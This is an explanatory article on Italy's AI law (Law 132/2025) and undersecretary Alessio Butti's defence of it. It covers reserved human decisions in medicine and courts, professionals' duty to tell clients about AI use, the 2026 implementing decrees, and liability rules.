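# Alessio Butti and the human role in Italy's AI law: health, courts, professions and work

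## Butti, the law and the principle that a person stays in charge

Italy's national law on artificial intelligence, Law 132 of 23 September 2025 (Law 132/2025), took effect on 10 October 2025. It made Italy the first EU member state with its own general framework law on AI, according to *La nuova legge italiana sull’IA* (2025), a client memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also applies directly in Italy. Articles 7 to 18 of the Italian law set rules for particular sectors, and four of these rules concern the role of people. Doctors make the decisions on care; judges decide cases; members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers and engineers, must tell their clients which AI they use; and an observatory at the labour ministry studies AI at work. All four rest on the idea that AI may help but a person stays in charge, which Alessio Butti,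 the government's undersecretary for innovation, repeated in public for a year and a half.

Butti belongs to Fratelli d'Italia, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. He is an undersecretary of state in the prime minister's office, a post below minister. He is responsible for technological innovation and the digital transition, according to *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo* (Cruciani, 2025). He still held the post on 26 November 2026, when he compared AI to the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 in a talk that Adnkronos reported in *Butti*.

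### His part in the bill

Some people called the bill the "Butti bill", though his name is not on it. Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented it. Butti followed it through Parliament and defended it in the press. He told the newspaper Avvenire that he had set up a committee of academics under Professor Gianluigi Greco and that a substantial part of its work had gone into the text. The law gives his office a continuing role. The health minister must agree the decrees on AI in the health service with whoever holds the innovation brief, and the Department for Digital Transformation in the prime minister's office prepares the national AI strategy.

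The cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, and the Senate passed it on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies amended it and passed it on 25 June 2025 by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The Senate gave final approval on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions.

*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025), the print of the bill that went back to the Senate, shows the Senate's version beside the deputies'. The deputies removed a requirement that AI for public bodies run on servers in Italy, and another that ethics committees approve the use of health data in AI research. They left the general rules on human control unchanged.

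### The general rules: articles 1 and 3

Article 1 promotes a correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in una dimensione antropocentrica", which means human-centred. The law does not define that term, since article 2 defines only AI systems, data and AI models. Its meaning has to come from article 3(3), which requires whoever develops or applies AI to respect people's autonomy and power to decide, prevent harm, keep the technology transparent and explainable, and ensure human oversight and intervention (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025).

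The power to decide gives a person more than oversight does, at least on paper, because someone who watches a system and can stop it may never take a decision. The sector rules lean toward requiring that power. They create reserved decisions that only a doctor or a judge may take, and elsewhere they mostly confine AI to support use, meaning that it helps a person who keeps the task.

Article 3(5), however, provides that the Italian law creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose AI models beyond those in the AI Act. Under article 1(2), everyone must also interpret and apply the law in conformity with the AI Act. How much article 3(3) requires of anyone therefore depends on what the AI Act already requires.

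The AI Act sorts AI into four classes of risk, listed in Governo italiano's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), a report accompanying one of the later decrees, as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans practices in the first class. It places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, in the courts and in medical devices. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting its output too readily, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules ensure that a person can step in, but they don't generally require a person to make the decision.

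The AI Act's original timetable is not a reliable guide to when a hospital, a court or an employer has to comply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and justice, and a year later for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In March 2025 Senator Rosa, one of the two rapporteurs who presented the Italian bill, still gave August 2026 as the end of the process. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products.

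Read together, the two laws leave article 3(3) with less force than its wording suggests. The AI Act already requires oversight of high-risk systems but not of ordinary chatbots, and article 3(5) prevents the Italian principle from adding a new requirement for those chatbots. The sector rules can escape this limit only because they bind people, such as doctors, judges, professionals and employers, rather than systems. The Italian law does not state this distinction, but without it article 3(5) would cancel much of what Parliament wrote a few articles later.

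### Butti's case for the law

Butti was arguing that technology should serve people before the law passed. On 18 April 2025 Espansione TV, a local broadcaster in Como, quoted him as saying that the bill aimed "not to control technology" but to make its development respect people. He added, "At the centre must be man, always, and technology at his service." The article's lines about AI never replacing human beings are the broadcaster's own words.

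By September Butti's argument had become more legal. He told Avvenire that the AI Act "touches only part of the issues", in an interview published the day after the final vote (Alfieri, *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali*). He said the Act regulates technical procedures and risk assessment but does not go into detail on ethics, while the Italian law provides a framework for business, public administration, health and justice, and is therefore "complementary" to the European regulation. He told Cruciani much the same that day, and added that the Italian law sets rules for defence, security and criminal liability, which he described as outside the Union's competence.

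This is partly right, since Law 132/2025 requires that a doctor always take the decision on treatment and the AI Act has no such rule. The contrast over ethics is weaker. Promoting "human-centric" AI is also a stated aim of the AI Act, and the principles in article 3(3) of the Italian law closely follow the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The Chamber also removed the bill's one concrete ethical procedure for health research, approval by ethics committees.

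The claim is even weaker on defence and security, because Article 6 excludes the activities of the intelligence services and the armed forces from the law, along with the national security activities of the cybersecurity agency and the police. These activities must still respect fundamental rights, and regulations under other laws are to settle how the principles apply to the intelligence services and the cybersecurity agency.

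Two weeks later, on 1 October 2025, the weekly Panorama published the phrase that best sums up Butti's position. In public administration and justice, AI would support decisions, with everything "traceable, explainable, with final human responsibility". He called the law "a compass, sector by sector", to prevent abuses and encourage useful applications. Da Rold, in *Butti*, quotes both phrases directly, but summarises the statements that AI can support diagnosis and care without replacing doctors and that the observatory will defend workers' dignity. Butti's quoted words on health concern research data.

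The law supports Butti fairly well on public administration. Under article 14, public bodies must make their use of AI traceable, and the person who uses it remains solely responsible for the resulting measures. Article 15 reserves court decisions to the judge but has no traceability requirement. Butti's phrase also includes "explainable", which the law supports only through the general principle in article 3(3), with the limits already described.

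### Is the law too generic?

Critics objected that the law states principles and leaves the real rules for later. In the Senate debate of 19 March 2025, Susanna Camusso, a senator from the opposition Democratic Party, said that some articles supposedly applied by themselves, yet the bill was "stuffed with delegations" to the government (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025). To her it looked more like a way of claiming to have done something than a working measure. Six months later, Alfieri reported the same complaint from several observers.

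In the delegations she meant, Parliament sets aims and limits, and the government then adopts a legislative decree, which has the force of law. Law 132/2025 contains three delegations, each for twelve months. Article 16 covers the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI; article 24(1) covers the changes needed to bring Italian law into line with the AI Act; article 24(3) covers unlawful uses of AI. Parliamentary committees give an opinion on each draft decree, but under articles 16 and 24(3) the government may go ahead without one after sixty days. The law also leaves several matters to ministers, including the membership of the observatory.

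Butti waived his reply in the final Senate debate, so his answer comes from the newspapers. He told Alfieri it was "not correct" to call the law generic. He said the government had already provided for a billion euros of public investment and had chosen two agencies that were already at work, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). The text, he added, had precise ethical and social references consistent with the Constitution.

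This does not answer the objection. The billion is the maximum that article 23 allows to be invested in companies' capital, and the article does not specify what a doctor or an employer may do with AI. The point about the agencies supports the critics' case. Article 20 names the agencies and divides the work between them, but article 24 left it to a later decree to give them the AI Act's inspection and sanctioning powers. The ethical references are the same principles that the critics found too general.

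Butti could have given a better answer in that interview by pointing out that the rules reserving decisions to doctors and judges, and requiring professionals to inform clients, needed no decree and applied from 10 October 2025. How much these rules change is open to dispute, but they state clearly who has to do what. The critics were right that Parliament left the hard choices on enforcement, liability and training data to the government, but they overstated their case about who makes decisions when AI is used.

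Butti told Da Rold that critics who saw only red tape in the law "make me smile", because a technology with such potential and such risks needed boundaries.

### The decrees of 2026

The government had a year to use the delegations in article 24. On 10 June 2026, late in that year, the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two legislative decrees. By then the government as a whole was using the language of human control. According to the cabinet statement, republished by the builders' association ANCE as *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), AI is a resource only under "an ethical and humanistic vision". *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (Briotti, 2026) reports that at the press conference Alfredo Mantovano, another undersecretary in the prime minister's office, presented Italy as the first nation with a comprehensive national law on AI.

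Both decrees are now in force.

| Step in 2026 | Legislative Decree 160: police use of AI, criminal and civil liability | Legislative Decree 179: powers of the authorities, training |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary cabinet approval | 10 June | 10 June |
| Draft sent to the Senate | 24 June | 3 July |
| Date of the decree | 9 September | 7 October |
| Publication | 15 September | 8 October |
| Entry into force | 30 September | 23 October |

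Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) and *Atto del Governo n. 421* (2026) give the dates on which the drafts reached Parliament. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the approval that the press reported in early August was the cabinet's final vote, on 4 August, on the decree on policing and liability. The other decree appeared in the official journal two days before the twelve months ran out.

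Decree 179 addresses the complaint about the agencies. It sets up Italy's system of inspections and sanctions for the AI Act, with ACN as the general market surveillance authority and AgID in charge of the bodies that certify AI systems, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* (2026). The data protection authority supervises AI in justice, biometrics and emotion recognition. The two agencies Butti had cited as proof that the law had substance therefore lacked this system for the law's first year. Article 3 of the decree restates the human-centred principle of Law 132/2025. Both draft decrees went to Parliament under article 24 of the law alone, not article 16.

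Butti spoke in Naples the day after Decree 179 took effect. He argued that technology needs rules, laws and sanctions, and that "man remains at the centre" with his dignity, according to Adnkronos' *Innovazione, Butti* (2026). In April 2025 he had described a bill that did not seek to control technology, so the stress on sanctions was new. But Law 132/2025 penalises acts such as spreading harmful deepfakes or manipulating markets with AI, and has no penalty for a person who simply lets the machine decide.

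## Decisions that stay with doctors and judges

Law 132/2025 uses different wording to reserve decisions to doctors and to judges. Under article 7(5), AI systems support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but the decision always rests with medical practitioners. Article 15(1) reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, weighing facts and evidence, and adopting measures such as judgments and orders.

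The rule for the courts is broader than the one for doctors because it covers the steps toward a judgment as well as the judgment itself. A judge who lets software weigh the testimony and then signs the result has given up a task that article 15 reserves for judges. Article 7(5) mentions only "the decision", although a patient's care involves many decisions. When a radiologist finds nothing on a scan, that may count as a decision or only as a step before one.

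In Italian, *magistrato* means a public prosecutor as well as a judge, so article 15 also applies to a prosecutor who orders a search. Article 7(5) mentions only the medical profession, although nurses and psychologists also make decisions about patients and may use the same software.

### What article 7 gives patients and doctors

Italian law already reserved medicine for doctors by making it a crime to practise without a licence. In September 2025, the national federation of doctors' and dentists' orders (FNOMCeO) presented the AI law to its local presidents in a circular, *Comunicazione n. 92*, which put article 7 under the label "medical act". Article 7 mainly adds an argument that doctors can use against an employer. If a hospital orders them to follow a program's output, it takes away a decision that the law leaves to them.

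Article 7(3) gives patients a right to be informed that AI is in use. The article does not specify when, how or in how much detail the hospital must tell them, and it gives them no right to refuse the software or to insist on a reading by a doctor alone. Article 7(2) forbids using AI to select patients or set conditions on their access to care according to discriminatory criteria. This ban clearly covers a program that ranks patients by ethnic origin. It less clearly covers one that uses neutral criteria but works worse for some groups because its training data included few of their members.

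Article 7(6) requires AI systems in health care, and the data they use, to be reliable and to be periodically checked and updated to minimise errors. It does not specify who must do the checks or how often. Because the requirement applies to the systems rather than the doctors who use them, article 3(5) also limits it, and its force depends largely on the AI Act and the EU's rules for medical devices.

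Article 10 provides for a national AI platform, mainly for care outside hospitals. AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services, designs, runs and owns it. The platform is to give "non-binding suggestions" to health professionals who take charge of patients and to doctors in their daily practice, and to help the public use community health centres. It may hold only the data strictly necessary for these services. AGENAS must specify the types of data and the security measures after obtaining opinions from the health ministry, the data protection authority and the cybersecurity agency ACN. It must do all this with its existing staff and money.

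Article 10 makes the state platform's suggestions non-binding, but a doctor may still feel bound by them. If a family doctor departs from the platform's advice and the patient then gets worse, the doctor can expect a lawyer to ask why. Following the advice is therefore safer for the doctor, even when it is wrong for the patient. Article 10 does not protect a doctor who disagrees with the platform on reasonable grounds. Such protection would have done more to keep the decision with the doctor than calling the suggestions non-binding does.

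### Butti's "robust" guarantees for health data

Butti told Da Rold that the use of data for research was recognised as a significant public interest and protected by "robust guarantees". Article 8 declares that public interest. It lets public and non-profit bodies and research hospitals reuse health data to develop AI without asking patients for fresh consent, once they have removed direct identifiers such as names. A general notice on the organisation's website is enough to inform patients.

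The main safeguard is that the organisation must notify the data protection authority of its security measures and risk assessment. It may begin after thirty days unless the authority blocks the project. The authority also keeps its ordinary powers to inspect, forbid and fine. These are real guarantees, but a project can go ahead if the authority does not respond, so their strength depends on how many notifications the authority can examine in a month.

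The Senate's version of article 8(5), printed by Senato della Repubblica, required ethics committee approval as well as this notification, but the Chamber removed the approval requirement. An ethics committee considers whether a study is worth doing and fair to the people whose data it uses, which is separate from whether the data are secure. Ethics committees keep their role under other laws, for example in trials of medicines, but article 8 no longer gives them one. Without that requirement, the law Butti was defending in October was less "robust" than the bill had been before June 2025.

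Reporting the final vote in Avvenire, Alfieri still wrote that article 8 allowed the reuse of sensitive data only if it was anonymised and the ethics committees approved. The text that the Senate had just passed contained neither condition. It allowed the reuse of data without direct identifiers, which can often still be traced to a person and so are not anonymous. Butti said in the same report that the government had wanted to give importance to data for non-profit research. Article 8 emphasises such research, but it also lets private companies in the health sector use the data if they work on a project with a public body, a non-profit or a research hospital.

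### Courts: from a list of uses to a reserved decision

The government's 2024 bill allowed AI in the courts only for organising and simplifying judicial work and for researching case law and legal writing. It reserved decisions on the law, the evidence and the measure to adopt to the magistrate. The version the Senate passed in March 2025 no longer limited AI to those uses, but it still reserved those decisions to the magistrate. The Chamber did not change that article.

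There is a case for dropping the list. Courts can use AI to transcribe hearings, translate documents or find a passage in a file of ten thousand pages, and a closed list can lead to disputes over whether each new tool is "simplification". But a list is much easier to enforce. Under the 2024 wording, a lawyer challenging a judge's use of AI had to show what the judge used it for, whereas under article 15(1) the lawyer has to show how the judge reached a conclusion, which usually only the judge knows.

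The justice ministry now decides some of the matters that the list covered. Under article 15(2), it regulates the use of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and ancillary administration. Until the AI Act is fully implemented, it also authorises any testing or use of AI systems in the ordinary courts under article 15(3), after consulting the two national AI authorities, AgID and ACN. This second power does not cover the administrative and tax courts. It has no fixed end date, so any delay in implementing the AI Act prolongs it.

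One objection to this arrangement concerns the independence of judges. The Constitution makes the minister responsible for organising court services, but leaves intact the powers of the High Council of the Judiciary (CSM), which governs magistrates' careers and discipline. Article 15 requires the ministry to consult two government agencies but does not mention the CSM. The choice of a tool can also go beyond organisation, because a search engine that ranks precedents influences which ones a busy judge reads. The ministry that authorises it is part of a government that is often a party in court.

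Ministerial authorisation was probably better than the alternative in 2025. Without a common authorisation, individual magistrates would have chosen their own tools, and some would have pasted confidential files into commercial chatbots. The objection is weak for transcription or scheduling but strong for tools that rank, summarise or draft. Requiring the ministry to obtain the CSM's opinion would have answered much of it with little extra burden.

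On 8 October 2025, two days before the law took effect, the CSM adopted its own recommendations on the use of AI, which turn part of the old list into professional guidance. They advise magistrates to use systems the ministry authorises for judicial work, rather than general commercial chatbots, and accept the use of AI for tasks such as legal research and organising an office.

Article 15 requires the magistrate to make the decision, which is a stricter requirement than the "final human responsibility" Butti promised for traceable, explainable AI in the courts. A person can be responsible for a conclusion that someone or something else reached, as a minister is for the acts of a whole department.

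### Software that clears scans

Breast screening is a good test of article 7(5), because AI is already changing how many doctors look at each image. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared that practice with a system in which software first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read most images and two read those with the highest scores, each using the software's marks as an aid.

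Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, found between one screening and the next, were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

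An Italian hospital could adopt the Swedish system under article 7(5), because at least one doctor reads every image and decides whether to call the woman back. The software determines how many doctors read each image, which affects her care but is closer to organising work than to diagnosis. The patient would have to be able to find out that AI was used.

The next step, in which the software clears the images with the lowest scores and no doctor sees them, is a harder case. Article 7(5) suggests that clearing a healthy woman's scan is still a decision for a doctor, even though nothing happens to her afterwards. It makes AI a support in prevention and diagnosis as well as in treatment, and the software has nothing to support if no doctor takes part. The article also appears to be about the care of patients, which weakens the argument a hospital might make that its doctors took the decision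 in advance by setting the score below which the software clears an image. Setting that score is a decision about the programme as a whole.

If this interpretation is right, article 7(5) may one day forbid a form of screening that is cheaper and no less accurate. The Swedish trial cannot show whether such screening already exists, because a radiologist still read every image. It does show that fewer human readings need not mean worse care.

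### When the doctor follows the machine

The opposite problem arises when a doctor reads every scan and simply agrees with the software. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

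| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment exaggerates the danger in some respects. No patient depended on the answers, and a system in use should be wrong far less often than in 12 cases out of 40. But the experiment used no real software, so better models do not make its result obsolete. They may even make the problem worse, because doctors have less reason to doubt a system that has been right many times before.

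These findings are compatible with the Swedish ones, because the trial measured how a whole screening programme performs, while the experiment isolated the cases in which the AI is wrong. Article 7(5) keeps a doctor in charge for such cases. Yet even the very experienced radiologists, who had all made the decision themselves, as the article requires, were wrong in them more often than right.

### The judge who signs a summary

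A judge in a long fraud case might ask an authorised program to summarise the evidence, read only the summary and sign a judgment based on it. The judge would have adopted the measure and might have interpreted the law unaided, but the program would have done some of the weighing of evidence by selecting what to leave out. If it omitted the one email that contradicted the main witness, the judge would never have weighed that email. On its wording, article 15(1) forbids relying on the summary alone, but it does not forbid using the summary as a guide to a file the judge then reads.

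The parties would have trouble finding out which of the two happened. Article 7(3) gives patients a right to know about the use of AI, and article 14 requires public bodies to make their use of it traceable. Article 15 gives litigants neither protection. The AI Act partly fills the gap. It classes systems that help judges research and interpret facts as high-risk, with an exception for some merely preparatory tasks, and it requires those who use high-risk systems in decisions about people to inform the people concerned. But the parties would dispute whether a summary of evidence is merely preparatory.

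Older rules supply some of the consequences that article 15 lacks. The Constitution requires judges to give reasons for their decisions, and a party can appeal if those reasons are missing, contradictory or at odds with the file. Disciplinary law punishes magistrates who improperly hand their own tasks to others, though its drafters had people in mind. These rules work against a careless judge who relied on an incorrect AI summary, but they do little if the summary happened to be right, even though the judge handed over the decision in both cases.

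EU data protection law comes closest to a test for decisions that are human in form only. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect a person. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a person make the final decision therefore did not by itself avoid the restriction. The case was about loans, and it is unclear how far courts will apply its reasoning to diagnoses or court rulings.

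The government wrote a more demanding rule in its 2026 draft decree on policing and liability. According to the explanatory report that the Senato della Repubblica printed with the draft, the police must have qualified staff review AI results before these affect anyone's legal position, and must document the review so that others can trace it. The record identifies who checked what, though it does not prove that the officer thought hard. Articles 7 and 15 of the AI law have no equivalent, although patients and defendants seem to need one as much as suspects do.

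### Who pays for harm

The same decree, now in force as Legislative Decree 160, deals with compensation. The June 2026 draft set out the compensation rules in detail. The changes that Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported after the cabinet's final vote concerned facial recognition.

If a hospital using AI misses a patient's cancer, the draft printed by the Senato della Repubblica lets her ask the court to order the hospital or the software's maker to hand over evidence, once she has shown that her claim is plausible. This includes the system's logs, its risk documents and information on how people were to supervise it. If the opposing party withholds these documents without good reason, the judge considers the other evidence and then treats her account of the facts as admitted. A third party who refuses must pay between 1,500 and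 10,000 euros. The patient can also sue in the court where she lives.

The draft makes it easier for the claimant to prove causation, which is often the hardest point when nobody can explain why a program gave a certain output. If someone breached a duty under the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. The claimant still has to prove the breach and the fault, according to the explanatory report. A certificate that the system complies with the AI Act does not by itself free the defendant from liability.

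This presumption applies to breaches of the AI Act, so it does not cover the duty to leave the decision to a doctor, which comes from article 7(5) of Law 132/2025. A patient benefits from the presumption if she shows that the hospital gave oversight of a high-risk system to untrained staff, but if she shows only that no doctor decided on her treatment, she has to prove causation in the ordinary way. The government could have extended the presumption to breaches of article 7(5) with a few words, which would have given the rule Butti promoted most a legal consequence of its own.

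The draft also lets the victim claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer, up to the insured sum. But it imposes no duty to insure, as NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) pointed out. This matters more for a claim against a small software company than for one against a hospital, because a 2017 law already requires hospitals to carry insurance or set aside equivalent funds.

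Criminal law applies only in serious cases. The draft creates an offence of failing to adopt safety measures or human oversight for high-risk AI, punishable by one to five years in prison if this results in a concrete danger to life or safety. Gross negligence is enough for an offence, but carries a lower penalty. A clinic manager who let such a system run unsupervised could face prosecution, but a doctor who agreed with it too quickly probably could not, because oversight was in place even though it failed.

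Judges rarely pay for harm caused by their rulings. Under a 1988 law, the injured party sues the State, which can then recover part of the money from the magistrate. Since a 2015 reform, the grounds for suing have included misrepresenting the facts or the evidence, which would cover a judgment based on a false summary. A judge's ordinary weighing of the evidence gives no right to compensation, but this protection is meant for judges who have weighed the evidence themselves.

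## What professionals must tell their clients

Article 13 of Law 132/2025 covers the intellectual professions, such as law, engineering and accountancy. Under Article 13(1), professionals may use AI only for instrumental and support activities, and the intellectual work that the client pays for must predominate. Unlike the articles on doctors and judges, Article 13 does not reserve any decisions to the professional. Article 13(2) requires professionals to inform clients about the AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language, to protect the relationship of trust.

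An engineer who uses AI for one calculation and never mentions it respects the limit to support use but breaks the duty to inform the client. Letting a program design a whole bridge goes well beyond support use, even if the engineer tells the client.

Butti said little about this article. He did not include professionals among the fields he listed for Avvenire in September 2025. Answering senators in committee on 16 July 2025, he called the bill a starting point for later measures on subjects including work and welfare, but did not name the professions (Senato della Repubblica, *Commissioni 8ª e 10ª riunite*, 2025).

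### When the professional's own work prevails

Article 13(1) does not specify how to measure whether human work prevails. Suppose a lawyer has to write a forty-page brief. She talks to the client, chooses the arguments and gives them to an AI program, which drafts thirty-six pages in two minutes. She writes the other four herself, then spends five hours checking every citation and rewriting the weak passages. A colleague with a similar case gets a similar draft, skims it for ten minutes and signs it.

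| Measure | Lawyer who checks for five hours | Colleague who skims for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Her work prevails | His work prevails |
| Value to the client | Her work probably prevails | Depends on how good the draft was |
| Judgement | Her work prevails | The program's work prevails |
| Responsibility | Her work prevails | His work prevails |

Time is a poor measure of whether human work prevails, because a faster program makes the test easier to pass. Even the colleague would pass, since she worked five times as long as the software. If pages are counted instead, both lawyers fail, and so would one who copied standard clauses from her own old brief.

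Measuring by value is closer to the article's wording, which refers to the work the client pays for. But the answer would then depend on the quality of the draft, which neither lawyer knew in advance. Five hours of checking changed only a few words if the draft was already excellent, but may have saved the case if it contained an invented ruling.

Responsibility cannot be the measure either, because then no professional could ever break the limit. Both lawyers signed the brief, so both are responsible for it.

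Article 13(1) is best read as requiring the professional's judgement to prevail, because this test separates the careful lawyer from the careless one. This reading also fits the civil code, which lets professionals use assistants under their own direction and responsibility, as when a senior lawyer checks a trainee's draft. Ingrao and Marinelli read the article similarly in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, a commentary on the law's articles on work. In their reading, AI may help human intellectual work but never replace it. Compliance is hard to prove, since a signed brief looks the same whether or not anyone thought about it. A lawyer who wants to show that her judgement prevailed needs to keep her notes and corrections.

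Besides requiring that human work prevail, article 13(1) limits AI to instrumental or support activities. A strict reader could argue that writing the brief is the legal service itself. On that reading, both lawyers broke the rule, however carefully one of them checked the brief. The professional bodies are more lenient and treat drafting as support.

### What the client has to know

The main dispute is over whether professionals must name the AI tool they use. La Nuova Procedura Civile (2025), a law journal, published two model notices for lawyers, one of which leaves out the type of AI. In its notes, the journal argues that the law does not expressly require this information and that the choice of tool is part of the firm's know-how. It compares this to lawyers not telling clients which manuals or databases they consult. It also argues that the law's word "exhaustive" describes only the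 language of the notice.

The journal is right about the grammar, but article 13(2) requires "the information relating to the AI systems used", which is hard to give exhaustively without identifying the systems. Ingrao and Marinelli think the professional must tell the client which systems are in use. The comparison with manuals is also weak, because an online AI service may receive the client's file and a manual does not. Some clients will care a great deal which company runs the service.

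Article 13 does not mention the risks of AI or the handling of client data, but other rules partly cover both. Article 4(3) of the same law requires clear and simple information on data processing connected with AI, so that users can understand the risks and exercise their right to object. EU data protection law requires professionals to tell clients who receives their personal data. A guide by the Ordine degli Avvocati di Torino, the Turin bar, lists this notice and a privacy impact assessment among the steps to take before a lawyer starts using AI on client data. These rules protect people rather than companies, so a firm that wants to keep a product formula confidential has to rely on article 13 and its lawyer's duty of secrecy.

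The Italian law adopts the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes a writing assistant built on a language model and a search engine that generates its own answers, but not a spell-checker that compares words with a fixed list. Senator Mancini pointed out in July 2025 that the Italian version of the Act says "deduces" where the English says "infers", and warned in a motion printed with the record of the Senato della Repubblica that this could stretch the definition to software that is not AI.

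Article 13 has no exception for trivial uses. Read literally, it requires nearly every professional in Italy to notify clients, because ordinary word processors and search engines now contain AI. A sensible reading would limit the duty to systems that contribute to the client's work. But a cautious professional will disclose everything, including the email program, and clients will learn little from such a list.

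The article also does not specify when the professional must give the information, and it does not require the client's consent. A client who objects can ask the lawyer to work without AI. If the lawyer refuses, the client can end the engagement but must pay for the work already done.

### The notices professionals use

Engineers were the first to act. Their national council's committee on information engineering, C3I, issued a document stamped 9 October 2025, the day before the law took effect. C3I's *Impatto della Legge 132/2025* (2025) accepts AI for complex structural calculations, forecasts of energy use, and drafts of reports and drawings. Engineers must explain to clients how and why they use AI and with which tools, without overly technical language or raising false expectations.

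C3I's own example is less demanding. In its sample note for a technical report, the engineer discloses the use of AI tools for predictive simulations, under professional supervision and validation, but names the tools only when the work concerns critical infrastructure. The note also reaches the client only in the final report, when the work is finished, while the ethics rule that C3I proposes in the same document requires engineers to inform the client beforehand.

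C3I also writes that under the law the decision must always remain human. Parliament wrote that rule for doctors and judges, and Article 13 does not contain it. It is still a good standard for engineers, and it supports using judgement as the measure of what prevails.

Other professions give clients this information in paperwork at the start of the job. The accountants' national council published a model clause for members' contracts, according to Finanza e Fisco's *Uso dell’Intelligenza Artificiale*. The Piedmont psychologists' order drew up a notice for clients and patients, *Informativa sull’utilizzo di sistemi di Intelligenza Artificiale (IA)* (2026). It limits AI to auxiliary purposes such as summarising texts, searching documents and preparing drafts that involve no decision.

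The psychologists' notice states that the practice "may" use AI. This wording is convenient because one form covers every patient, but a patient who reads it still does not know whether a program summarised their own sessions. The other model from La Nuova Procedura Civile is better in this respect because it gives a closed list of tasks, starting with research into case law and legislation, and the client can hold the lawyer to that list. The best approach would be to provide a notice like this at the start and a short note at the end on what the professional did with AI, as in the engineers' sample.

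### Breaches and invented citations

Article 13 sets no penalty, so the consequences come from older rules. According to C3I, engineers who hide their use of AI may breach the existing code of ethics, with sanctions from a warning to removal from the register. C3I also says that if a program gets a structural calculation wrong and the engineer failed to supervise it, the engineer is liable for the damage and, in serious cases such as a collapse, may face prosecution. It proposes an explicit ethics rule because disciplinary bodies would otherwise have to stretch general articles to cover these cases.

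A client whose only complaint is that the professional did not disclose the use of AI has a weaker case. If the lawyer's brief was good, the silence caused no loss that a court could easily measure. Under the civil code, defective consent makes a contract voidable, although C3I suggests that the contract may be null. A voidable contract stands until the client persuades a court to annul it, for example by showing that the professional deceived the client and that the client would not otherwise have signed.

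Insurance may do more to encourage disclosure. C3I warns that an insurer could treat undisclosed use of AI as gross negligence, or as a breach of the duty to inform, and refuse to pay. An engineer who might have to pay for a cracked building without insurance has a strong reason to add a two-line disclosure to a report. C3I also advises engineers to tell their insurers if they use AI regularly and to ask for explicit cover.

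The best-known Italian cases concern what lawyers told the court rather than their clients. On 14 March 2025 the business section of the Florence court considered a brief that cited non-existent rulings. The lawyer said a colleague at the firm had found them with ChatGPT without the lawyer's knowledge. The court criticised the failure to check the citations but refused to award extra damages for abusive litigation, because they only reinforced a defence the party had already put forward.

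On 21 October 2025, eleven days after article 13 took effect, the regional administrative court of Lombardy found that a lawyer had used generative AI in court documents without verifying the output. It sent the file to the competent bar council to consider disciplinary action, as Ingrao and Marinelli report. The court reasoned that whoever signs a document is responsible for it, regardless of who or what drafted it.

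Both cases show the limits of the disclosure duty. The Florence lawyer did not know the firm was using the tool and so could not have told the client about it. A firm therefore needs to track its staff's use of AI before it can inform clients. In the Lombardy case, even full disclosure to the client would not have removed the false references. The references still needed checking, which article 13(1) implies if judgement must prevail.

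### Training and fees

Article 24(2)(f) of the law, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale text, required the government to provide for AI training by the professional bodies, and for fees that vary with the responsibilities and risks of using AI. Legislative Decree 179 of October 2026 does both. The professions' national councils have six months to set a minimum number of hours on AI in their continuing education rules, according to professione Architetto's *IA, cosa cambia per i professionisti con il Dlgs* (2026). A broader reform of the professions, which the Senate passed on 3 August 2026 and sent to the Chamber, would also make hours on AI and its ethical limits compulsory. It would require professionals to take out liability insurance too, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl professioni*.

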